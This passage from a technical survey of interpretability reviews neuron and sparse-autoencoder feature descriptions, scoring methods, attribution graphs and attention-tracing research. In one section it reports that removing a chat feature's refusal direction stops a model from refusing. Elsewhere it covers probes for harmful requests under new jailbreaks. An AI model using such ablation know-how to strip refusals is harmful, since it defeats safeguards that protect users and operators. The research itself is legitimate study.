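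BERT read each sentence separately, with no text before it, so neuron 221 computed the same function of the sentence every time and only the sample of sentences differed. The contextual n-grams in German present a different problem, because a neuron's response to the same three tokens depends on the text before them. Top examples from a single corpus can't reveal either problem. The team's advice to use several datasets addresses the sampling problem directly, but it helps with the context problem only if the datasets happen to include the right contexts.

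### What the scores measure

A good scoring method should give a bad description a low score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, brought the scoring methods of 19 studies into one framework. Every method computes its score from two lists over the same inputs. One list records how active the unit was on each input, and the other records whether the description fits that input.

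A popular way to check a description of a unit is to show people the inputs that activate the unit most and ask whether the description fits them. This check is weak because it measures only the share of active inputs that the description covers, so a vague enough description always gets a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues call this share recall, because they treat the description as a prediction of when the unit will be active.

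They illustrate this with six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on pets. The description "animal" has a recall of 1, the same as the correct description "pet". Precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron, has the opposite weakness, giving "dog" a 1 although the neuron also responds to cats. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

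The researchers turned this idea into two tests. In the first, they removed half of the correct description's positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the second, they added false positive labels, which imitates one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scoring methods, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC failed, as did computing a correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, a method earlier studies used for both neurons and sparse features.

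None of the five would have revealed the mistake about neuron 221 on Quora data alone. Suppose the neuron is active on 100 questions about songs and 100 sentences with dates, and the description is "questions about the meaning of a song". If the test set contains only Quora questions, precision, recall and F1 are all 1. If it contains both kinds of sentence, precision is still 1, but recall falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. The framework separates the choice of test data from the choice of score, and under it the test data shouldn't overlap with the data used to write the description. This prevents overfitting to particular sentences, but a description written from one sample of Quora questions would still score well on another, so the test data have to come from a different source.

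*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes another check, which is to generate new texts from the description and test whether the unit responds to them. This can reveal that the unit needs something the description leaves out. It is less useful for finding other things the unit responds to, because a description about songs would not lead anyone to generate a sentence about the Battle of Britain.

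### A drinks feature that ignores coffee

Some sparse features need a particular context. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features in each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature descriptions.

One feature in layer 18 had the description "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It was active mainly on tokens that followed "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison" and "drank poison", and was not active on the word "coffee" alone. The feature seems to track something like the position where a drink is expected. Most passages in which people drink something mention coffee, wine or another ordinary drink, so a model reading the top examples could easily conclude that the feature detects the drinks themselves.

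The description of a feature in layer 17 made its dependence on context easier to guess. The feature was supposed to cover coffee's origins and cultural significance, and it responded to "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A third feature responded to "coffee" even in the middle of scrambled letters. All three descriptions mention coffee without specifying how much each feature depends on the surrounding words.

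Ronge and colleagues found other mismatches. A layer 29 feature described as "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", because it tracked the token "coff". In layer 18, five features had descriptions related to coffee, so the researchers wrote ten terms to suit each description and checked which feature responded most strongly. The intended feature did so for only two of the five lists. Another feature, described as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

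The researchers went looking for these examples, so we can't tell from them how many features have such problems. The contexts were also only a few words long. If "cup of" can switch a feature on, a system prompt might well do the same, but this study didn't test one.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activation vector x at one token and turns it into a much longer list of feature activations z, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds x from that list:

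z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W determines when one feature is active, and the matching column of D is the direction which that feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. Over T tokens, training minimizes

L = (1/T) Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₖ |zₜₖ| )

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalizes feature activity, so that each token uses only a few features, and λ sets the balance between the two. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the K most active features at each token.

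The SAE works on one token at a time, so context reaches it only through xₜ. Suppose a system prompt adds a vector v to xₜ. The input to feature k's ReLU changes by wₖ·v, where wₖ is row k of W. If that input is −0.2 without the prompt, the feature is inactive, and adding the prompt activates it if wₖ·v is greater than 0.2.

In a TopK autoencoder, a feature can also drop to zero without any change in its own input. Suppose K is 3 and the three active features have values of 5, 4 and 2. If the system prompt activates another feature at 6, the feature at 2 drops to zero. Anyone watching only that feature would conclude that the model had stopped representing its concept.

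The corpus separately affects which features the SAE learns, through the average over T. A concept that rarely occurs in the training text contributes almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to make the SAE learn a feature for it. Attribution graphs built from sparse features inherit both dependences.

### Treating each token as a fresh start

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the training loss contains an unrealistic assumption about text. They read it as a problem of finding the most probable feature activations. On this reading, the squared error measures how well the features fit the data, and the penalty expresses what one believed about the features beforehand. If R(z) is the penalty at one token, that prior belief is

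P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

This product has one factor per token, so it treats the tokens as independent. A Harry Potter feature would be no more likely to be active after fifty tokens about Harry Potter than after fifty tokens about anything else. The factors are also identical, so the number of active features should have the same distribution at the start of a text as hundreds of tokens later.

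Lubana and colleagues measured two language models on a general text corpus and found that activations at later positions varied along more dimensions, which is consistent with the models accumulating concepts as they process more text. The activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation.

The argument has a gap, though, because a penalty that treats tokens as independent doesn't force the features to behave independently. If x contains information about Harry Potter at every token of a page, an SAE can keep the same feature active throughout. The loss doesn't penalize this consistency, but it doesn't encourage it either, and whether that does much harm is an empirical question.

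Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier text predicts and a remainder:

xₜ = Dz_pred,ₜ + Dz_new,ₜ

A small attention mechanism computes z_pred, the predictable part, from the earlier activations, using the current activation to weight them. An ordinary sparse encoder then represents the remainder as z_new. The sparsity penalty applies only to z_new, so z_pred can be dense and persist from one token to the next.

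The researchers trained this method and three standard kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B activations from a billion tokens. On web text, the new method's reconstruction error was 0.139, about the same as the best standard SAE's, but its features represented different information. The researchers separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and compared each part with the features using CKA, described earlier. The new method's predictable features had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow part. The standard SAEs' features had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.37 to the slow part and were closer to the fast part, at 0.54.

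Some of this follows from the design, since anything predictable from earlier text will tend to change slowly. The tests on language are more informative. In 50 artificial stories, the predictable features were much more alike for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while standard SAE features showed little of this difference. The team also tested sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb but readers first take "old man" as a noun phrase. Clustering the predictable features gave the correct reading, while clustering the standard features gave the misleading one.

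The method only partly solves the problem of producing written descriptions. The predictable part, which holds the context, appears in these experiments as similarity maps and clusters that a person has to interpret. The remainder suits the usual automated pipeline, but the researchers acknowledge that the method still assumes it is independent from token to token.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests another reason why descriptions of individual features mislead. If a concept occupies a curved surface in activation space, as the weekdays do in forming a ring, each feature may cover only a patch of it. Someone interpreting one feature alone could then find no meaning or a false one, although the features together describe the surface well.

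### Twenty-seven autoencoders and six changes to a prompt

Until recently, there was little systematic evidence on how much a word's context changes which features are active at that word. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 27 pretrained SAEs from eight language models on 1,000 short prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." They changed each prompt in six ways while preserving one phrase, and always read the features at the last token of that phrase.

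They wanted to find features that change in a consistent way. For feature f, let δ be its activation in a changed prompt minus its activation in the original, and let h_f be the average size of δ over all the variants, ignoring its sign. Each of the six changes came in five kinds, with up to three wordings of each kind. A feature qualified if it was among the 400 with the largest h_f and moved in the same direction for at least four of the five kinds. The score for a prompt is the average h_f of the 20 largest qualifying features, or of all of them if there were fewer:

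score = (1/|S|) Σ h_f, summed over the selected features S

Because activations have different scales in different SAEs, Mei and Ma divided each SAE's scores by their average over the six changes. A value of 1 in the table means an average response. The last column gives the number of features active both before and after the change, divided by the number active in either case.

| Change | Example | Score | Features in common |
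|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | Put a sentence about an office window first | 1.47 | 38% |
| Distracting context | Put a remark about bicycles first, to be ignored | 1.34 | 36% |
| Instruction wrapper | Put a request to restate and answer first | 1.20 | 39% |
| Format wrapper | Put "Prompt:" first | 1.16 | 38% |
| Punctuation | Add a comma after "tickets" | 0.53 | 69% |
| Word substitution | Replace "Maya" with "Olivia" | 0.31 | 78% |

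Added context and wrappers scored higher on average than the two local edits in all 27 SAEs. They also scored higher for each of the 1,000 prompts when the researchers averaged across SAEs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because inserting a sentence changes more of the text than inserting a comma. Still, the format wrapper in the example adds only one word, and such wrappers replaced about half of the active features on average. In Pythia-70M, Mei and Ma also blocked the model's attention to the inserted sentences. This cut the response to irrelevant context to 5.5% of its original size and the response to distracting context to 9.6%, so nearly all of the effect in that model came through attention to the added text.

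The active features can change without their descriptions being wrong. A feature that responds to instructions, for example, should become active after one. But among the selected features, decreases made up 63% to 77% of the total change under the four kinds of added text, even though the sentence about Maya was still there in full. Some of the weakened features may only mark the beginning of a text, which would be harmless. Finding out would require checking their descriptions, which the study doesn't do.

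It does show that the changes can affect a detector. The researchers trained probes on SAE features to recognize harmful requests in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then froze them. Under every change the AUROC stayed above 0.90, but 4.2% to 9.5% of the decisions changed. Setting only about 20 selected features back to their original values inside the probe reversed 72% of the errors.

### Probes built from features

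Sparse features might make probes more robust. If each feature stands for one concept, a probe that uses only a few relevant features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared logistic regression on raw activations with probes on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. It used eight tasks in Gemma-2-9B where the test data differed from the training data. Three tasks changed the language of the text. Three others asked for facts about historical figures, and the test versions altered the spelling of names or used cartoon characters. The last two used existing, more extreme versions of tests for grammar and logical entailment. The SAE probes often generalized worse than the probes on raw activations.

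The researchers then used the feature descriptions to look for the cause of poor results on three tasks. For each task, they took the eight features that best separated the training classes and had a language model rank the descriptions by relevance. For detecting the phrase "living room", the top-ranked feature was described as "mentions of living rooms" and the lowest-ranked one as covering materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for logical entailment. For the third task, recognizing politicians, Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the probe needed all eight features. Removing irrelevant features helped a little in two cases, but it is unclear how much of the remaining loss came from relevant features that didn't respond as they should to the new text.

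Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task closer to practical use in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that used unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. Linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones.

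Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they tried several ways of training them on it. These methods worked about equally well and closed only part of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

One likely cause is that the SAE loses information when it compresses the activations. In an image-recognition example from *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier on the original representation reached an F1 of 0.998, while the best combinations of features from two types of SAE reached 0.897 and 0.752. The classifier had the advantage of training on the labels, so the comparison somewhat overstates the loss.

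### Web text and chat

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the training text by training two SAEs for the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings and number of tokens. They trained one on the Pile, a large general corpus, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

The two SAEs looked fairly similar on standard measures. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in activations and the Pile SAE explained 75%. On Pile data, the chat SAE explained 74% and the Pile SAE explained 81%. A researcher might reasonably accept a loss of six or seven points for the convenience of using one SAE everywhere.

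The difference was much larger for a concept that matters mainly in chat. The researchers computed a refusal direction by difference of means, using activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests, and then tried to rebuild it from a few SAE features. A single feature from the chat SAE did this so well that beating it took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE. That chat feature was mostly active just after a harmful request, while the closest match in the Pile SAE seemed to respond to harm in general, including words like "bomb". Removing the chat feature's direction from the activations was also better at stopping the model from refusing.

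Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile while violent text is common, so a separate feature for the instructions would be of little use to the SAE. They also trained an SAE on the original Qwen model's activations from chat text, before the model had any chat training. This SAE reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately than one trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile, so at least for this direction, the text mattered more than the version of the model.

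They trained only one SAE per condition. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two large SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. The Pile and chat SAEs would therefore have differed somewhat even if they had been trained on the same data. A gap of 32 features to one seems too large for the starting weights to explain, but without repeated runs we don't know how large the gap usually is.

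### Adapting features to new text

The obvious fix is to train on the text of interest. In *Domain specific SAEs*, Jacob Drori compared several ways of doing this for Gemma 2B. Training a new SAE on the target domain or continuing to train a general one preserved the model's performance best. Adding a second SAE alongside the general one preserved performance less well, but it found rarer features, and raters who didn't know which method had produced each feature judged its features to be of higher quality.

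*FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains the SAE on text the model generates, to avoid material the model can't represent well. The resulting features were clearly more stable across random starts than those learned from instruction datasets, but the advantage over ordinary web text was smaller.

All of these methods require more training, and new features need new descriptions. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, try to avoid both by adjusting only D, the part of the SAE that rebuilds activations. They assume that new text moves the model's activity into directions that the old D covers poorly. To measure this, they take the r directions that carry the most activation on the new text and the r main directions of D. With Π_new and Π_D as the projections onto these two sets, the mismatch is

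Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_D‖

The method first rotates D so that its main directions match those of the new text, choosing the rotation that changes D least. It then refits D to reconstruct about 2,000 activations from the new text, with penalties for differing too much from the rotated version. For GPT-2 Small, this takes half a second, while training a new SAE took about 39 minutes.

To check whether the adjusted features matter to the model, the researchers removed the 32 most important ones and measured how far the model's score for its prediction fell. A larger fall means the explanation found features the model depends on more. For GPT-2 on prompts designed to provoke false answers, the fall was 1.13 with the old SAE, 1.28 after full retraining and 1.30 with the adjustment. On financial filings, the figures were 0.67, 0.80 and 0.81.

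These gains shrank in the largest model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, where the same measure rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. There is also some doubt that matching the main directions fully explains why the method works. When the researchers used only the rotation on a related type of network, the mismatch fell from 7.63 to 0, but the importance measure dropped from 0.74 to 0.44. Using both steps left a mismatch of 1.59 but raised the measure to 0.96.

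The adjustment doesn't change W, so every feature is active on the same texts as before. The top examples therefore stay the same, as does any description based on them, whether or not the description was right. For the same reason, the method can't undo the changes in active features that Mei and Ma measured.

Adjusting D changes the effect assigned to each feature. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt for which GPT-2 predicts "American". They added up how much three features raised the scores of nationality words relative to other words. The total was −0.55 with the old D and +1.39 with the adjusted one. The features had the same activations in both cases, so an accurate description of what activates them would not have shown that their estimated effect on the output had changed sign.

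## Explaining attention, which brings the context in

Context reaches neurons and sparse features only through attention heads, so without describing attention we can report that context affects a component but can't explain how.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head compares the current position i with every position j up to and including i. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual streams at those positions, the head computes

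score: sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

weight: Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

output: zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

Researchers call W_Q xᵢ the query and W_K xⱼ the key. Real models also multiply the scores by a constant before applying the weight formula, known as softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. The query-key part of the head (W_Q and W_K) determines where the head attends, and the value-output part (W_V and W_O) determines what it copies from there.

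Suppose a head at the end of a prompt attends to two names, "Sally" and "Tom". Copying a name with a weight of 1 makes the model favor that name by 10 points when it predicts the next token. The table shows how an instruction earlier in the text could change the head's effect.

| Situation | Attention scores | Weights | Points for "Sally" | Points for "Tom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Sally 2, Tom 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
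| Instruction changes the query | Sally 0, Tom 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| Instruction attracts attention | Sally 2, Tom 0, instruction 3 | 0.26, 0.04, 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The value-output part is the same in every row. Someone who studied only that part would learn that the head copies names, but couldn't predict which name. In the last row, both names' attention scores are unchanged, but the head's effect on "Sally" has fallen by 70% because some attention goes to the instruction instead.

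### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how an Anthropic model produces one output from one prompt. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and all later ones.

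Substituting these features for the feed-forward blocks produces a replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To make the replacement match the original exactly on a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms for the difference between the features' output and the real one. They also fix the attention weights, and the factors that normalize the residual stream, at their values from the original run.

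Freezing the attention weights makes the graph linear. If Aᵢⱼ is a constant, doubling a feature's activation at position j doubles what reaches position i. If Aᵢⱼ could change, doubling the activation would also change a score, and through the softmax it would change the weight of every other position. With everything frozen, the input to a later feature t is a plain sum over earlier features s:

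h_t = Σₛ aₛ · w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the earlier feature's activation, and w(s→t) is the sum over all routes from s to t through attention heads and the residual stream. Each term becomes an edge in the graph. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so the method prunes the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behavior.

A replacement that matches the original exactly on one prompt may still work differently. To check, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

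### What the frozen weights hide

The graphs include the information that moves between positions but don't explain why it moves, which for some prompts is the part we want explained. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. When the model chooses option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer back to the letter B but doesn't show how the model recognized the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

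The omission can also make a word seem unimportant. In one prompt, an 18-layer model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the N. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect this is because it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

An explanation can leave out a system prompt in the same way. If the system prompt makes a head attend to a different part of the conversation, the graph contains the new attention weights as constants. Comparing graphs with and without the system prompt would show that the edges had changed but not why.

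The graphs normally show only active features, so they omit any that the context has suppressed. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. In another case, a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

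Researchers have continued to freeze attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does so in Qwen-3 models, where computing the attributions takes a few seconds to a minute or two. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still describes attention routing as outside what these explanations cover.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but part of the connection between two transcoder features is the same for all prompts. When one feature affects another at the same position through the residual stream alone, the strength of the connection is the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads, so it depends only on the transcoder's weights. Ameisen and colleagues call this dot product a virtual weight.

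Most virtual weights are hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and nearly every pair has some connection. Two features can have a large virtual weight even if no real text activates both, in which case the connection never affects the model. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

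The researchers tried to filter out interference by multiplying each virtual weight V by a measure of how active the earlier feature s is when the later feature t is active:

adjusted weight = V · E[aₛ a_t] / E[a_t]

E is an average over a corpus. Pairs of features that are never active together get a weight of zero, and the list for the game feature became much easier to understand. But the result is no longer independent of context, because chat data and web text would give different averages. The adjustment also removes connections through which one feature reliably keeps another inactive, since those features are never active together. It doesn't cover connections that pass through attention.

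Limiting the range of inputs worked better. The team took all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most connections among those features made sense. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. This is a general account of addition, but only in one prompt format.

Broad labels can also make a feature seem more general than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted the word did so in only some contexts.

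### Breaking attention scores into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to explain attention scores. They train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which turns the stream at each position into a sum of features plus a bias and an error. A score multiplies the streams at two positions, so writing both as sums and multiplying them out gives one term for each pair of features:

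a_f · a_g · (v_f · W v_g)

Suppose feature f is active at the query position and feature g at the key position, with activations a_f and a_g and directions v_f and v_g. The pair adds a_f a_g (v_fᵀ W v_g) to the attention score, where W combines W_Q and W_K into one matrix. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the expression in parentheses equals 0.5, the pair adds 3. The contributions from all pairs, together with the bias and error terms, add up to the full score. A researcher can then sort the pairs by the size of their contributions and read the feature descriptions.

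Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads each edge passes through. The number of possible routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so they draw edges only between features in adjacent layers. They can then divide each edge into contributions from individual heads. However, this makes the effects of feed-forward blocks nonlinear, whereas they were linear with transcoders, and an edge may hold only for inputs very close to the original prompt.

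In one example, the team asks Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if the color is red. Some heads attend from the color word back to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the first group and lowers those of the second, while "red" and "banana" have the opposite effect. The team had expected the model to recall a banana's color and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

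To test this, the researchers kept the question about yellow but changed the query input to these heads, weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The first group of heads attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to check "18+5=23", where a feature for numbers spaced five apart interacts with the number being added.

This mechanism would have been very hard to find with attention frozen, because the main difference across prompts was which heads carried the information. The features at "banana" also differed somewhat, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

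This method explains attention scores rather than weights, so it can miss competition like that in the last row of the Sally and Tom table. Researchers can inspect the other positions by hand, but the method doesn't yet identify the important competitors automatically. Kamath and colleagues also warn that their labels describe what a head does on the prompt they studied. They generally expect the head to have other roles elsewhere.

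*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead simplifies the model's attention, by training GPT-2 further so that most attention connections become zero. On ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the influence between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. These simpler explanations apply to the retrained model, which may not use context in the same way as the original.

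### Tracing attention on each prompt

ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues describe in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), works with the weight after softmax and so takes competition into account. It needs only one run of the model and no trained replacement. To explain why a head attends from one token to another, it takes four steps:

1. Choose the head and the two tokens.
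2. Write the residual stream at one of the tokens as a sum of what each earlier component added to it.
3. Split the head's query-key matrix into separate channels by singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into pairs of directions. Each combination of an earlier component and a channel is a possible signal.
4. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then remove the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold.

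The removed signals are the explanation. The method finds these signals for both tokens, then repeats the process for the heads that produced them, working back toward the input. For GPT-2 Small on one task, the resulting circuits averaged 85 components and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method.

A language model then writes a description of each signal from text that activates it strongly. Franco and colleagues count a signal as interpretable if a judge model accepts its description significantly more often for those texts than for random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This standard is low, meant only to separate signals from noise. The descriptions also come from a general corpus, so they can be misleading for the same reasons neuron descriptions can.

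The most useful result comes from comparing GPT-2 Small's circuits across prompts. In a standard test, the model must complete a passage about one person giving something to another by supplying the recipient's name. The circuits formed two clear groups, according to whether the recipient was named first or second. The recipient is second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" and first in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to".

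Head 9 in layer 9 helps copy the recipient's name whether the recipient comes first or second, but very different signals direct its attention in the two cases. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. When the recipient comes first, that signal would be useless, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. The model would appear to do the same thing in both cases if we only listed the heads involved.

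The prompts group differently in other models. Pythia-160M's circuits depended more on surface wording than on the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language, even though circuits for different languages shared many components.

When a feed-forward block produces one of the signals that feed into attention, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the block to do so. The threshold in the last step comes from a rule of thumb, and a different value would produce a different circuit.

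### One head across a whole corpus

Researchers can look for a rule that describes an attention head on all text, rather than explaining it on one prompt. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) did this for head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that this head consistently pushed the model away from the right answer, but they had no general explanation for it.

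McDougall and colleagues propose a three-step mechanism. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance, and the head then lowers the model's score for repeating the token. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favor another "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In narrow tasks where copying is correct, the same mechanism lowers the score of the right answer.

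The weights support this account. In an idealized test on single tokens, the head's query-key part gave the predicted token the highest score for 95.72% of the vocabulary. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens that the head's value-output part suppressed most.

To find out how much of the head's behavior this explains, the researchers removed everything else it does. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own scores. They replaced the rest with an average. They then measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities on web text, and compared it with the change from removing the head's direct effect on the output completely:

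share explained = 1 − (average change with copy suppression kept / average change with the whole effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

This rule is more likely to hold in new contexts than the earlier description of a head that opposes right answers, because it includes the relevant part of the context. Applying it requires knowing what the model is about to predict and whether that token has already appeared. But McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head activates in different contexts, or how strongly. The 76.9% is also an average over web text, so the share could be much lower for some kinds of prompt.

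### Predicting attention from token types

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) offers a more general baseline for any head. The baseline is what the head would do given only which tokens are present, with no information about their order or meaning in that text.

From about two million tokens of web text, they compute W(s,t), the average attention that a token of type s pays to type t when t is present. They also compute μ(t), the average vector that the head copies from tokens of type t. For a new text, they divide the averages by their total over the types present:

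predicted weight: Â(t) = W(s,t) / Σ W(s,t′), summed over the types t′ in the text

predicted output: ẑ = Σ Â(t) μ(t)

Suppose "to" pays an average of 0.3 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to "the". In a text where those are the only tokens available, the predicted weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The deviation is 1 minus the cosine between the head's real output and the predicted output. The two may differ because the head attends to unusual places or because the tokens it attends to carry information specific to this text.

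The next table divides the average deviation over all heads in GPT-2 Small between these sources. The last column shows how much the loss rose when the researchers replaced attention with the prediction. An increase of 2.3 means the model typically gives the correct token about a tenth of its former probability.

| Prompts | Deviation | From unusual attention | From context in the tokens | Rise in loss |
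|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with a repeated sequence | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 9.19 |
| Five examples of a task | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 9.90 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens without repetition | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.82 |

Deviation is higher when the model needs the context to continue a repeated sequence or infer a task. But it is as high for unrepeated random tokens as for ordinary text, even though real attention doesn't help predict random tokens. Adler and colleagues attribute this to random sequences being unlike the corpus used to compute the averages. An unusual system prompt might raise the deviation for the same reason, even if the model wasn't using it.

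The team averaged each head's output over all appearances of a token type, then compared the average with the prediction to find the heads that deviated most. The top 20 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads included three induction heads and five heads that copy names, one of which was the head whose signals changed with the order of Jack and Kelly. Five more carried information about position in the text, four seemed to carry content such as the document's topic, and the team could not confidently explain the other three.

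Heads that attend to the previous token ranked near the bottom, although induction depends on them. The prediction for such a head is poor in any one text, but the errors cancel out over many texts because the averages reflect which words usually appear next to each other. A low rank doesn't mean a head ignores context. The head may apply the same rule in every text, and later heads may use its output in ways that vary with the text. The copy suppression head isn't in the top 20 either.

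The method also shows when models begin to depend on context in this way. Early in training, replacing attention with the prediction for the 1,000 most common token types left the loss of three Pythia models almost unchanged. The increase in loss from this replacement grew sharply around the time induction heads form. This happened after about the same amount of training data in all three models, although the largest had 75 times as many parameters as the smallest.

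### Simplified attention on unfamiliar data

Explanations of attention usually simplify it by keeping only the largest terms or the main directions. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar data still matches it on new data.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the queries and keys in the second layer, either by keeping only their main directions or by grouping them into clusters and replacing each with the center of its cluster. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns.

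On new patterns, the original model was almost perfect, while the simplified ones diverged considerably. On sequences nested more than ten deep, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight directions did worse, particularly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The main directions seem to have captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but missed finer distinctions that the model needed in the new cases.

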